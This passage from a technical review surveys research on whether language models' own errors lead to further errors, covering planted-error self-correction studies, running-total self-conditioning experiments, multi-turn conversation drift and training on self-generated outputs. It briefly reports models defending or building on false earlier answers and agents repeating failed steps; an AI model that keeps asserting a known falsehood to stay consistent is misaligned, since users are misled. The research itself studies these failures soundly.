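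The sample is also small and uneven. ALLaM-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, supplied 72 of the 111 answers. Qwen3.6-27B supplied 21 and was the only model that clearly did better with the true fact than with the other wrong one. Of its 14 comparable answers, 3 had a later error with the true fact and 7 had one with the other wrong fact. Larger models may benefit more from a correct fact, but 14 answers are too few to draw a conclusion from. A better test would use questions that each model answers correctly on its own.

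### False facts in a model's reasoning

When a model thinks before it answers, an early false statement has more opportunity to affect the answer. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer each of their questions 100 times. They extracted the factual claims it made while thinking, except those that gave away its answer, and had the same model check each claim separately with a web search.

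| Questions | Correct answers when all facts in the reasoning were true | Correct answers when at least one was false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

These gaps exaggerate the effect, because a model that knows little about a subject is likely to get both the related facts and the answer wrong. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same question. They plotted the success rate with false facts against the success rate without them and fitted a line for each dataset. The slope was 0.84 for SimpleQA and 0.86 for EntityQuestions, whereas they would expect a slope of 1 if false facts made no difference. If the lines pass close to zero, a model that answers a question correctly 50% of the time when the facts are true does so about 42 or 43% of the time when one is false.

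Even this smaller effect is uncertain. Some questions had only ten attempts of one kind, and a success rate measured from ten attempts is typically off by about 16 percentage points when the true rate is 50%. Random error on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line, so the slope could be below 1 even if false facts did no harm. The researchers also never replaced a false fact with a true one, so they can't rule out that an attempt already going wrong produces both a false fact and a wrong answer, without the fact causing the answer.

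When they chose only attempts that mentioned facts, accuracy was 30.2% on SimpleQA and 58.4% on EntityQuestions. Choosing only those whose facts were all true raised it to 31.3% and 59.8%. The gain was just over one percentage point on each set, so false facts in the reasoning can explain only a small part of this model's wrong answers, unless they were so common on some questions that no attempt was free of them.

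Reasoning helps overall despite this risk. Gekhman and colleagues found that giving a model a list of facts from its own reasoning helped it answer even with thinking switched off. Without thinking, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but it answered correctly when given its own list of the other kings. Calderon and colleagues had also concluded that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have already stored.

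### Can a model take back an error?

An early mistake is less likely to spread if the model corrects it. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), Silver, Sun and colleagues planted mistakes in solutions to school mathematics problems. Either the model under test or another model wrote the first 100 or so tokens of each solution. A third model then inserted an error, such as changing 1.5 to 15, and the model under test finished the solution.

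| Model | Correct with no planted error | Correct after an error in its own text | Correct after an error in another model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |
| QwQ 32B | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |

Errors badly hurt most of the models other than DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, which are reasoning models. If self-written text were the problem, the models should have done worse with it, but it usually mattered little who had written the surrounding text, and QwQ recovered much better in its own. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ checks its work reliably only when the text is in its usual style.

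The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of opening had different wording, and the planted errors may have been easier to notice than natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found that models recognised planted errors much more often than natural ones. They trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights on multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles, and put deliberate mistakes, followed by corrections, in a fifth of the examples. On Sudoku, one model recognised 94% of planted mistakes but only 8% of those made by an otherwise identical model trained without planted mistakes. On multiplication, another recognised 83% of planted mistakes and 20% of natural ones.

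The natural mistakes were of a familiar kind, since on multiplication the method for planting errors could reproduce 95 to 99% of them exactly. Even when a model announced a mistake, it often wrote the same wrong step again. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model still gave the wrong step the highest probability. A model tends to make mistakes where its judgement is wrong, and it may use the same judgement to check them.

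#### The same error in two roles

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put an identically worded error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, so that only its apparent author changed. A model usually points out the mistake when a user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own answer begins with the same sentence, it often stops there without correcting it.

Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and measures it as

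blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On a set of school mathematics problems, 14 models without reasoning training reached the correct answer 88.1% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 18.3% when it was in their own answer. These averages give a blind spot, or relative drop in accuracy, of 79%. The average blind spot across all three sets of questions was 64.5%. It was small in reasoning models, which sometimes did slightly better when the error was in their own answer.

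Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. The models could therefore still solve the problem after reading the false text, but without that prompt they seldom went back to check it. Tsui attributes this to finetuning data. In the ordinary finetuning datasets Tsui examined, at least half of the answers contained no word such as "Wait" or "However" that might signal a correction. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical answer contained 30 to 170 such words. Finetuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of this kind reduced its blind spot by 76%.

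We can infer little from the blind spot about how many real errors a model could have corrected. Small models corrected only 4 to 11% of their own mistakes when Tsui put those mistakes in the user's message. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 5% of the factual errors, and Llama 3.1 8B corrected 11%. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct most of the others, whether the errors seemed to be their own or the user's.

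A model with no blind spot may still not recover fully. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted passages of misguided reasoning into the thinking of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The models could usually tell when a passage answered a completely different question, but they often continued from it when it was in their own thinking. They struggled even to identify passages that attempted the right question but contained mistakes. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped, but after incorrect reasoning the models still reached at most about half their normal accuracy.

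### Consistent writing or a malfunction?

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for snowballing, exposure bias and training that teaches models to continue any text consistently, but they don't separate them. If the second is right, a model that defends its false answer may be imitating human writing correctly.

People who write something false usually go on to write things that agree with it. An author who believes that Lindqvist was born in 1934 will write that she was 21 in 1955. An author who notices the mistake will normally correct the date before publishing, so the finished text contains neither the error nor the correction. A model trained on such text should learn that a false statement is more often followed by statements that agree with it than by a retraction.

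A biography with a wrong birth year may also contain unrelated errors because its author was careless. Even a model that predicts human writing perfectly could learn this pattern and become more likely to invent Lindqvist's medal after writing the wrong year. So a rise in errors after the first one is not enough to show that the model has malfunctioned.

To separate the two explanations, let M(x) be the chance that the model's next claim is false after the prefix x, and H(x) the chance that the next claim is false when a person wrote the text. Let f be a prefix with a false statement and t the same prefix with the statement corrected. Then

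M(f) − M(t) = [H(f) − H(t)] + [(M(f) − H(f)) − (M(t) − H(t))]

The left side is the total effect of the false statement on the model. The first bracket is the part of that effect also present in human writing. The second is the additional effect in the model, where a malfunction would appear.

For example, suppose that people's next claim is false 50% of the time after the false prefix and 5% after the corrected one. If the model's figures are 60% and 15%, the false statement raises its error rate by 45 points, the same as in human writing. If they are 80% and 15%, the rise is 65 points, and the pattern in human writing doesn't explain the extra 20. The experiments above didn't include human figures, so we can't tell how much of the rise they found also occurs in human writing.

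The two explanations call for different training. If the model malfunctions on unfamiliar text, training it to better predict how people continue such text should help. If it is imitating writing that stays consistent with earlier statements, better prediction would preserve the false claims, so developers would have to reward corrections or true statements.

#### An experiment to tell them apart

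An experimenter could put the same false claim into passages written by people and passages written by the model, and then count the false claims that follow. The passages need different wording, because the model calculates the same probabilities after identical text, whoever wrote it. The experiment also needs versions of both kinds of passage with the claim corrected.

| Prefix | If the model imitates consistent writing | If unfamiliar text causes a malfunction |
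|---|---|---|
| A person's wording, true claim | Few false claims follow | Few false claims follow |
| The model's wording, true claim | Few | More |
| A person's wording, false claim | More | Few, apart from claims that depend on it |
| The model's wording, false claim | More, as with a person's wording | More, as with the model's wording and a true claim |

Both effects could occur together, and the four results would show the size of each. The experimenter would have to count claims that depend on the false statement separately from unrelated claims, since a wrong birth year leads to a wrong age under either explanation.

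The existing evidence favours consistent writing as the explanation, at least for snowballing. In Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, the model had usually written only the word "No" before it began to defend its answer, and a question followed by "No" is an ordinary prefix. Silver and colleagues came closest to testing different authors, but they compared two models rather than a model and a person, and they used mathematics problems. Tsui kept the wording identical and changed the role, so the result shows how models treat text in their own answers, not text they wrote themselves.

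Tsui reduced the problem with ordinary teacher forcing on text from other models, so that improvement didn't require practice on the model's own text. This weakens the possible reply that a lack of corrections in the training data is exactly what the exposure bias theory is about. The experiment by Wu and colleagues favors the theory, because learning to correct planted errors didn't prepare their models for natural ones.

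## When a model's own errors do lead to more errors

The best modern evidence that a model's errors cause further errors comes from tasks that need no recalled facts. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total of numbers from a list in their context. The models made new mistakes more often when the earlier conversation contained more wrong totals. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning.

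### Keeping a running total

Each model received a dictionary that matched 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. The user then sent one word per turn, and the model replied with the sum of all the values so far. The model only had to look up each word's number and add it to its previous answer, so it needed no stored knowledge or plan. In the main experiment, it had to reply without writing out any working.

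Suppose that the dictionary gives "alarm" the value 88, "coach" −31, "doubt" −64 and "cable" −32, and that the model makes a mistake at the second word:

| Word | Value | Correct total | Model's total | Correct total given? | Correct addition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 | Yes | Yes |
| coach | −31 | 57 | 47 | No | No |
| doubt | −64 | −7 | −17 | No | Yes |
| cable | −32 | −39 | −49 | No | Yes |

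Three of the four totals are wrong, but the model made only one mistake. Sinha and colleagues therefore used two measures. Task accuracy is the share of runs without a mistake up to a given turn, so this run counts as a failure from the second turn on. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model correctly updates its previous total, even if that total was wrong. By this measure, this run fails only at the second turn.

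Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first turn, but its task accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on, which is better evidence of compounding. The fall in task accuracy alone isn't evidence of it, because by the (1 − e)ⁿ formula a constant error rate of 4.5% per turn would produce the same fall. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up values or only add two numbers, so the difficulty came from doing both while keeping track of the total.

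Larger models lasted for more turns, even when smaller ones did just as well on the first turn. A small gain in accuracy can add many turns before the first mistake. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, about half of all runs contain a mistake after 69 turns. At 0.5%, this takes about 138 turns.

### Planting errors in the history

Turn accuracy could fall simply because the conversation gets longer. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. The histories were equally long, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

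Both the length of the history and the errors in it reduced accuracy. Even when the history contained no errors, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start. Accuracy dropped further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion weights, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect after 100 turns of correct history, but they still got worse when the history contained errors.

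The scoring method probably explains little of this result. It would lower the turn accuracy of a model that noticed the bad history and went back to the correct total, because the new total wouldn't follow from the previous one. But without written working, even the largest of these models couldn't reliably add more than about six values in a single turn, so they could hardly have recalculated a total from 100 values.

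Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in more realistic work by reading annotated records of failed runs by AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. In one case, an agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages are rough because they depend on the readers' judgement, and nobody replaced the earlier mistakes to see whether the agent would then have succeeded.

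### Models that think first

When Qwen3 models were allowed to think before each answer, errors in the history no longer affected them. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text in the most likely way. The software also deleted the thinking from earlier turns, and the new thinking didn't refer back to earlier answers. The models may therefore have ignored the bad history rather than read it and resisted its influence. Prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors.

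In a separate test, models received many words in a single turn and had to return the sum of their values. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 values with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An 80% success rate over 2,176 additions allows only about one uncorrected error per 10,000 additions. Thinking models reach such totals by writing out long calculations, so GPT-5 must have either made very few mistakes or corrected nearly all of them.

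Thinking gives less protection when a model reads a wrong solution. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem and told them to check these before writing their own. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one incorrect solution reduced the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, from 51.9% to 17.5%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 88.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 98.8%. Even when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong, most of the open models still did worse than without it.

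### Carrying an error forward

A long calculation can go wrong because the model makes new mistakes or because it correctly continues from an old one. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separated these causes by scoring each part of a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step, Qwen3-8B had to number the record, add two integers and say whether the record's code had appeared before.

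The model made no numbering errors over 8,000 steps, and its rate of addition errors stayed fairly steady. Mistakes about repeated codes rose from 0.2% of steps in the first half to 1.1% in the second. In an exploratory check, Serval counted only steps with no earlier errors. The rate still rose, from about 0.1% to 1.3%, so the model's earlier mistakes probably weren't the only cause. This check is based on only eight errors.

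Serval then added 10 to the number in one of the model's own answers. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. Each new number was one higher than the last, so the model made no further mistakes as measured by turn accuracy. When each step depends on the previous one, a single error can ruin the result without compounding.

Some reasoning depends less on every step being correct. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) planted an error in reasoning that had led to a correct answer, then had the model continue. The model reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45% of cases, corrected the error in 27%, and carried it through to a wrong answer in the other 28%.

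### Conversations that take a wrong turn

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when users reveal a task bit by bit. One problem is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the conversational version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, then gives one detail per message.

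Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when the details of a task were spread over several messages than when a single message contained them all. When the models received the same pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the wording explains little of the drop. In the longer conversations, the models often guessed missing details, answered too early and then relied on those answers. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did about as badly as the others.

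Restating every detail in a final message helped only partly. On four of the tasks, it raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when it received the same details with no earlier conversation. Something in the earlier conversation was therefore still lowering the score. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes one way this can happen, in which a model invents a detail early on and its later replies build on it.

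Newer models still have the problem. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), spreading tasks over several messages lowered the average accuracy of eight models from 91.7% to 55.4%. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 3 points on programming but 51 on database queries. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code that simulates 3D scenes, the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 also tended to fall as the number of stages grew. Neither study separated the effect of the model's own mistakes from other difficulties of long tasks.

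Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, came closer to doing so. They took 2,973 conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. Revealing the tasks gradually had lowered the five models' scores by 0.137 to 0.224, so their own replies seem to explain only a small part of the loss. But the effect varied widely by task. Removing the replies raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that involve calling software tools but lowered them by 0.133 on programming, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful code.

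Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in selected failed conversations. In 76 of 157 conversations scored as pass or fail, at least one replacement led to success. That figure overstates the effect, because each conversation had several chances to succeed and some would have succeeded anyway on a second attempt. In 40 conversations, replacing the reply raised the score by about 0.08 on average compared with reruns that left it unchanged.

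### Why most facts in a biography are different

Every answer in a running total depends on all the earlier ones, but most statements in a biography don't depend on each other. The model doesn't need Karin Lindqvist's birth year, for example, to name her university. Suppose a model has a constant 95% chance of getting each step right. After 40 additions, it has only a 13% chance of having made no mistake. A biography with 40 claims would still average 38 true claims and two false ones, a factual precision of 95%.

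Self-conditioning is more than this kind of dependence, because turn accuracy doesn't count starting from a wrong total as an error. It could therefore occur in biographies too, but there are two reasons to expect a weaker effect. The running-total task requires the model to read its last answer at every turn, whereas a biography mainly requires it to recall facts about a named person. The dictionary also gives the model everything it needs to recognise the earlier sums as wrong, but a model that doesn't know when Lindqvist was born can't tell whether a biography that gives 1934 is accurate.

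The experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this expectation, since falsifying the first sentence did not make GPT-4o's later claims less accurate. But they falsified only that sentence, while Sinha and colleagues could make any share of the history wrong. If half the earlier claims in a biography were false, the later ones might be less accurate.

### Imitation or exposure bias?

Sinha and colleagues describe exposure bias as a similar problem at the level of single tokens, but they suggest a different explanation for self-conditioning. Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. If the earlier conversation is full of wrong sums, a model that predicts text well may treat them as examples and produce another wrong sum. Snowballing may have a similar explanation, in which the model continues the text in a way that is consistent with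 what came before.

Experiments with planted errors can't show which explanation is right, because a history of wrong sums is both a bad example to imitate and unlike most training text. Other experiments are more informative. If imitation is the cause, it shouldn't matter much who wrote the earlier errors, and the new errors should resemble them.

Both predictions have some support. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers in either the user's message or the model's earlier replies. Both made models less accurate, and the harm generally grew as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Cheng and colleagues often used incorrect solutions from other models. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, models that had read an incorrect solution wrote new ones that were closer to it in structure than those written by models that started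 afresh.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models working as agents often repeat a tool request that has just failed. The probability of repeating it roughly doubled when the error message included the failed request, which gave the model a second example to copy.

Imitating earlier replies can lead to mistakes even when those replies were correct. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) gave models math problems one detail at a time and let them reply that they needed more information. Mistral-7B solved 17 of 48 problems when its earlier replies were left out, but only 3 when they were included. When they were included, it tended to keep asking for more information even after receiving the last detail.

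Two results fit exposure bias better than imitation. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, planted errors did not prepare models for their own errors. Self-conditioning also disappeared in the Qwen3 thinking models, whose reinforcement learning included practice on their own text. But that training changed the goal as well as the prefixes the models trained on, and the models stopped referring to their earlier answers. Imitation therefore explains more of the evidence, though exposure bias may still contribute.

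### When something else catches the error

Models recover much better when they receive correct information from outside. In Serval's experiment with the planted number, a reminder of the true count before every message brought all 20 runs back to the right number within two steps. A single reminder was less reliable. In another test, irrelevant text before each message disrupted the count, and Serval gave one reminder after the first mistake. Of 15 runs, four stayed correct to the end and five never recovered.

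Şenol found a similar benefit in 100-turn conversations about budgets, stocks and other changing quantities. When models saw the full conversation, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns. Accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher when a program replaced the conversation with a correct summary of the current figures. The summary was also shorter than the conversation and left out the model's earlier replies, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from correcting errors.

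With outside correction, long outputs can be reliable even if the model often makes mistakes, as Miranda argued. In 2026, for example, teams of AI agents wrote long mathematical proofs with the help of programs that reject invalid steps. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of getting each step right and can try each step up to ten times. If the checker catches every mistake and the attempts are independent, the agent has about a 99% chance of completing a 1,000-step proof. With one attempt per step and no checker, it would have almost no chance.

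These proofs are weak evidence about how well a model recalls facts without help. A proof checker can test whether a step follows from earlier ones, but logic can't establish when Lindqvist was born. A program that rejected 1934 would need a source for the correct date, and the model could then read the date from that source. Repeated attempts are also less useful when the model lacks a fact. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that reasoning mistakes tend to vary between attempts, so comparing several answers can expose them, whereas a model that lacks a fact fails every time.

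## Does training on the model's own outputs reduce factual errors?

If models make false statements because they never practised continuing their own text, such practice should make them more accurate. The benefit should be greatest late in long answers, where the model has written most of the text it is continuing and errors have had the most room to compound. Researchers have tried this kind of training since 2015, and some recent methods reduce factual errors substantially, but the clearest gains are on answers only a few tokens long. Two reasoning models that practised heavily on their own text also made more factual errors in long answers than similar models without that extra training.

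### Early attempts

Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2015, modifies teacher forcing by mixing the model's own tokens into the prefix. It keeps each true token with probability ε and otherwise substitutes one the model picked. The model must then predict the next token of the original training text. Training starts with ε close to 1 and gradually lowers it, so the prefix contains more and more of the model's own tokens.

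The method helped Bengio and colleagues win an image-captioning contest that year. In their tests, it raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. Using random words instead of the model's own raised the score from 28.8 to 29.2, so part of the gain may have come from training on prefixes that contain errors of any kind. When the model saw only its own words throughout training, the score fell to 11.2.

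Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that scheduled sampling gives the model the wrong target. Suppose that half of the training texts are "Paris France" and half are "Rome Italy". If the software replaces "Paris" with "Rome", the original text still continues with "France", so the model learns to write "France" after "Rome". Once the model has learned how often each city comes first, the prediction with the lowest loss is

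ε × P(second word | first word) + (1 − ε) × P(second word)

where P stands for frequencies in the training text. At ε = 0.5, the model writes "Italy" after "Rome" only 75% of the time, and as ε approaches zero it ignores the city altogether. A model that minimised this loss perfectly would make factual errors that teacher forcing would have avoided. Huszár suspected that scheduled sampling had worked in practice because training stopped before the model reached this solution.

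Other researchers tried adversarial training, the approach behind ScratchGAN, in which a second network judges the text. The network that writes the text trains on its own output, so it sees the same kind of prefixes in training and in use. Early papers reported better text than teacher forcing produced, but *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that most of them measured quality and ignored variety. A teacher-forced model can also trade variety for quality by sampling at a lower temperature. On one artificial task where a lower score is better, four adversarial methods scored between 6.91 and 8.74, while a teacher-forced model scored 9.40 at temperature 1 and 5.50 at temperature 0.4. Across a range of temperatures, teacher forcing gave the better combination of quality and variety on every measure in the paper.

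In *ColdGANs*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) later reported an adversarial method that compared well with teacher forcing on three tasks, including summarisation. The earlier failures of adversarial training are weak evidence against exposure bias in any case. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) noted that whether exposure bias is serious is a separate question from whether the proposed remedies improve text. Adversarial training is unstable and could fail for that reason even if exposure bias is a real problem.

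### On-policy distillation

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the predictions of a larger "teacher". The older methods use prefixes from a fixed set of texts, as in teacher forcing. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, let the student write the text instead. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Decide at random, with a set probability λ, whether the next batch of answers will come from the student or from a fixed collection.
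2. If it will come from the student, give the student a batch of prompts and let it write the answers.
3. At every token of each answer, have both models compute their probabilities for the next token from the same prefix.
4. Adjust the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

When λ is 1, the student writes every prefix. This avoids Huszár's objection because the target is the teacher's prediction for the prefix the student actually wrote. If the student has written "Rome", a good teacher predicts "Italy".

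Agarwal and colleagues used a teacher with about 3 billion weights and students with 77 million to 800 million. On-policy distillation improved the students about 2.1 times as much as the older methods did on summaries, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. They warned that distillation alone might not make summaries more faithful to their sources, since large teachers also invent details, so they added reinforcement learning with a reward for summaries that followed from the source document. *MiniLLM* (2023) reported similar benefits for on-policy distillation in following instructions, but it measured text overlap, GPT-4 ratings and human preference, not factual precision.

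Developers now widely use on-policy distillation, mostly to improve reasoning. But *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that carefully tuned training on teacher-written text could pass on the teachers' skills about as well.

#### Learning new facts

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, tested whether a student model learns facts through on-policy distillation. Their artificial facts were 25 random tables, each giving an output digit for every pair of input digits. The teacher learned all 25 tables, and the student learned 20. The student then trained on multi-step calculations that used the other five, with the teacher's probabilities as its target.

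They varied the source of the prefixes and, separately, the direction of the KL divergence in the loss. Standard on-policy distillation reduces KL(student ‖ teacher), which weights each token by the student's probability. If the student gives the correct answer almost no probability, that answer has almost no influence on training. KL(teacher ‖ student) weights each token by the teacher's probability instead, so the student has to make the correct answer more likely. The table gives accuracy on single lookups in the five new tables.

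| Who wrote the prefixes | Loss | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | KL(student ‖ teacher) | 11% | 33% |
| Student | KL(teacher ‖ student) | 54% | 94% |
| Teacher | KL(teacher ‖ student) | 54% | 93% |

Changing the loss made a large difference, but using prefixes generated by the model itself made almost none. These prefixes did help with multi-step calculations, where each step uses earlier results and a model's own errors most clearly lead to further ones.

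On-policy distillation, the standard method, did no better with real facts. Tang and Yang trained a teacher on 809 questions about events and other facts from 2026, after which it answered 84.6% of them correctly. After on-policy distillation on the same questions, the student's accuracy fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. With a different teacher, the student's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 17.4% to 23.9%. These experiments tested learning new facts and giving short answers, so they can't rule out that training on self-written prefixes helps a model use facts it already has in a long answer.

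### Reinforcement learning on one-fact questions

Reinforcement learning can help models recall facts they already have. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions with a short answer, such as a name, and no written reasoning. They removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions, so a model couldn't raise its test score by memorising training answers.

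For each training question, the model wrote five answers, and a larger language model scored each one 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong. Training then made answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. For example, if one of the five answers is correct, the average is 0.2, so the correct answer is 0.8 above average and each wrong one is 0.2 below. If all five have the same score, the question provides no information about which answers to favour.

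Yang and colleagues compared this with three other methods. Supervised finetuning trained the model on the correct answers supplied with the questions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it to prefer the correct answer to a wrong one that it had often given before training. The third method sampled five answers to each question from the model, trained it on one of the correct ones if there were any, and repeated the process with the updated model. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions, a benchmark of general factual questions, and on SimpleQA.

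| Training | Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions, OLMo-2-7B | Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleQA, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 22.8% | 21.4% | 5.4% |
| Supervised finetuning | 29.5% | 25.4% | 23.7% | 5.4% |
| DPO | 30.5% | 23.1% | 22.9% | 5.1% |
| Finetuning on its own correct answers | 36.7% | 25.3% | 27.0% | 5.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 46.4% | 36.9% | 34.1% | 4.7% |

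Reinforcement learning also raised the accuracy of a model with 72 billion weights from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions. No method meaningfully improved any of the three smaller models on SimpleQA. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the questions, since a model that almost never answers correctly almost never earns a reward.

The gains may be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. In a check on 100 answers from before training and 100 from after, human annotators marked 56 and 64 as correct, a gain of 8 points, while the automatic judge marked 45 and 59, a gain of 14. The samples are small, but some of the measured improvement may come from correct answers becoming easier for the judge to recognise.

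#### Answers the model could already reach

Yang and colleagues sampled many answers per question from the models before and after training to find out where the new correct answers came from. One or two attempts after training often did as well as 16 or 32 before it. The gap between the original and trained models narrowed substantially at 256 attempts, so the original models could already produce most of these answers, and training mainly made them more probable.

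The trained model correctly answered some questions that the original model got wrong when it gave its most probable answer. It got about 52% of these questions right when the correct answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 random samples, but only 6 to 13% when the correct answer had never appeared.

A correct answer among 256 attempts doesn't prove that the model knew the fact, because a question about a country or a year has so few plausible answers that one of the guesses could be right. Guessing explains much less of the improvement in the trained model's first answer, especially on facts that weren't in its training questions. The results fit the WikiProfile finding that models often store facts they can't recall.

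#### Why this isn't a cure for compounding

These gains must come from changing what the model writes after a correct prefix, which is often just the user's question. An answer a few tokens long is already wrong once it contains its first error, so stopping that error from compounding can't make the answer correct.

A researcher who knew only about the rise from 30.2% to 46.4% and that the model had been trained on its own outputs could easily conclude that this training had fixed the mismatch between training and generation.

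#### Own outputs and negative feedback

Finetuning on the model's own correct answers beat ordinary finetuning by about 7 points for Llama and 3 for Qwen, but made no difference for OLMo. These gains may not come from the model having written the prefixes itself, since its own answers also contain fewer of the unfamiliar facts that cause problems in supervised finetuning.

Reinforcement learning added another 7 to 12 points. It also made wrong answers less likely, whereas the other method trained only on correct ones. DPO also used wrong answers but gained little from fixed pairs, so negative feedback alone wasn't enough. Yang and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from combining fresh attempts with both positive and negative feedback. That is plausible, but the methods also differed in how many answers they used and how long they trained.

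Changing the reward had a larger effect than switching to the model's own answers. When Yang and colleagues rewarded only answers that matched the reference wording exactly, Llama's gain shrank from 16 points to 2. The model was still training on its own outputs, but many correct answers no longer earned a reward.

### Long answers and what the reward pays for

Long answers are a better test of exposure bias. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) measured factual precision on six sets of prompts, including requests for biographies. They first compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with similar models that don't reason at length before answering. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason about facts, first by finetuning it on its own most accurate answers and then with either DPO or reinforcement learning.

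| Model | What the training favoured | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Comparison for DeepSeek-R1 | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mainly correct maths and code | 44.7% | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Comparison for QwQ-32B | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ-32B | Mainly correct maths and code | 38.3% | 27.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 |
| Llama, finetuned | Its own most accurate answers | 55.9% | 17.5 |
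| Llama, finetuned, then DPO | The more accurate of two answers | 67.8% | 25.7 |
| Llama, finetuned, then reinforcement learning | Precision and overall quality | 68.1% | 29.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ were trained extensively on their own outputs, yet they made a larger share of false claims than their counterparts did. QwQ also stated more true facts than its counterpart, so part of its higher error rate may come from attempting more claims. DeepSeek-R1, however, stated fewer true facts. Chen and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy was neglected during reinforcement learning for maths and code, although they didn't test this by changing the reward for those two models.

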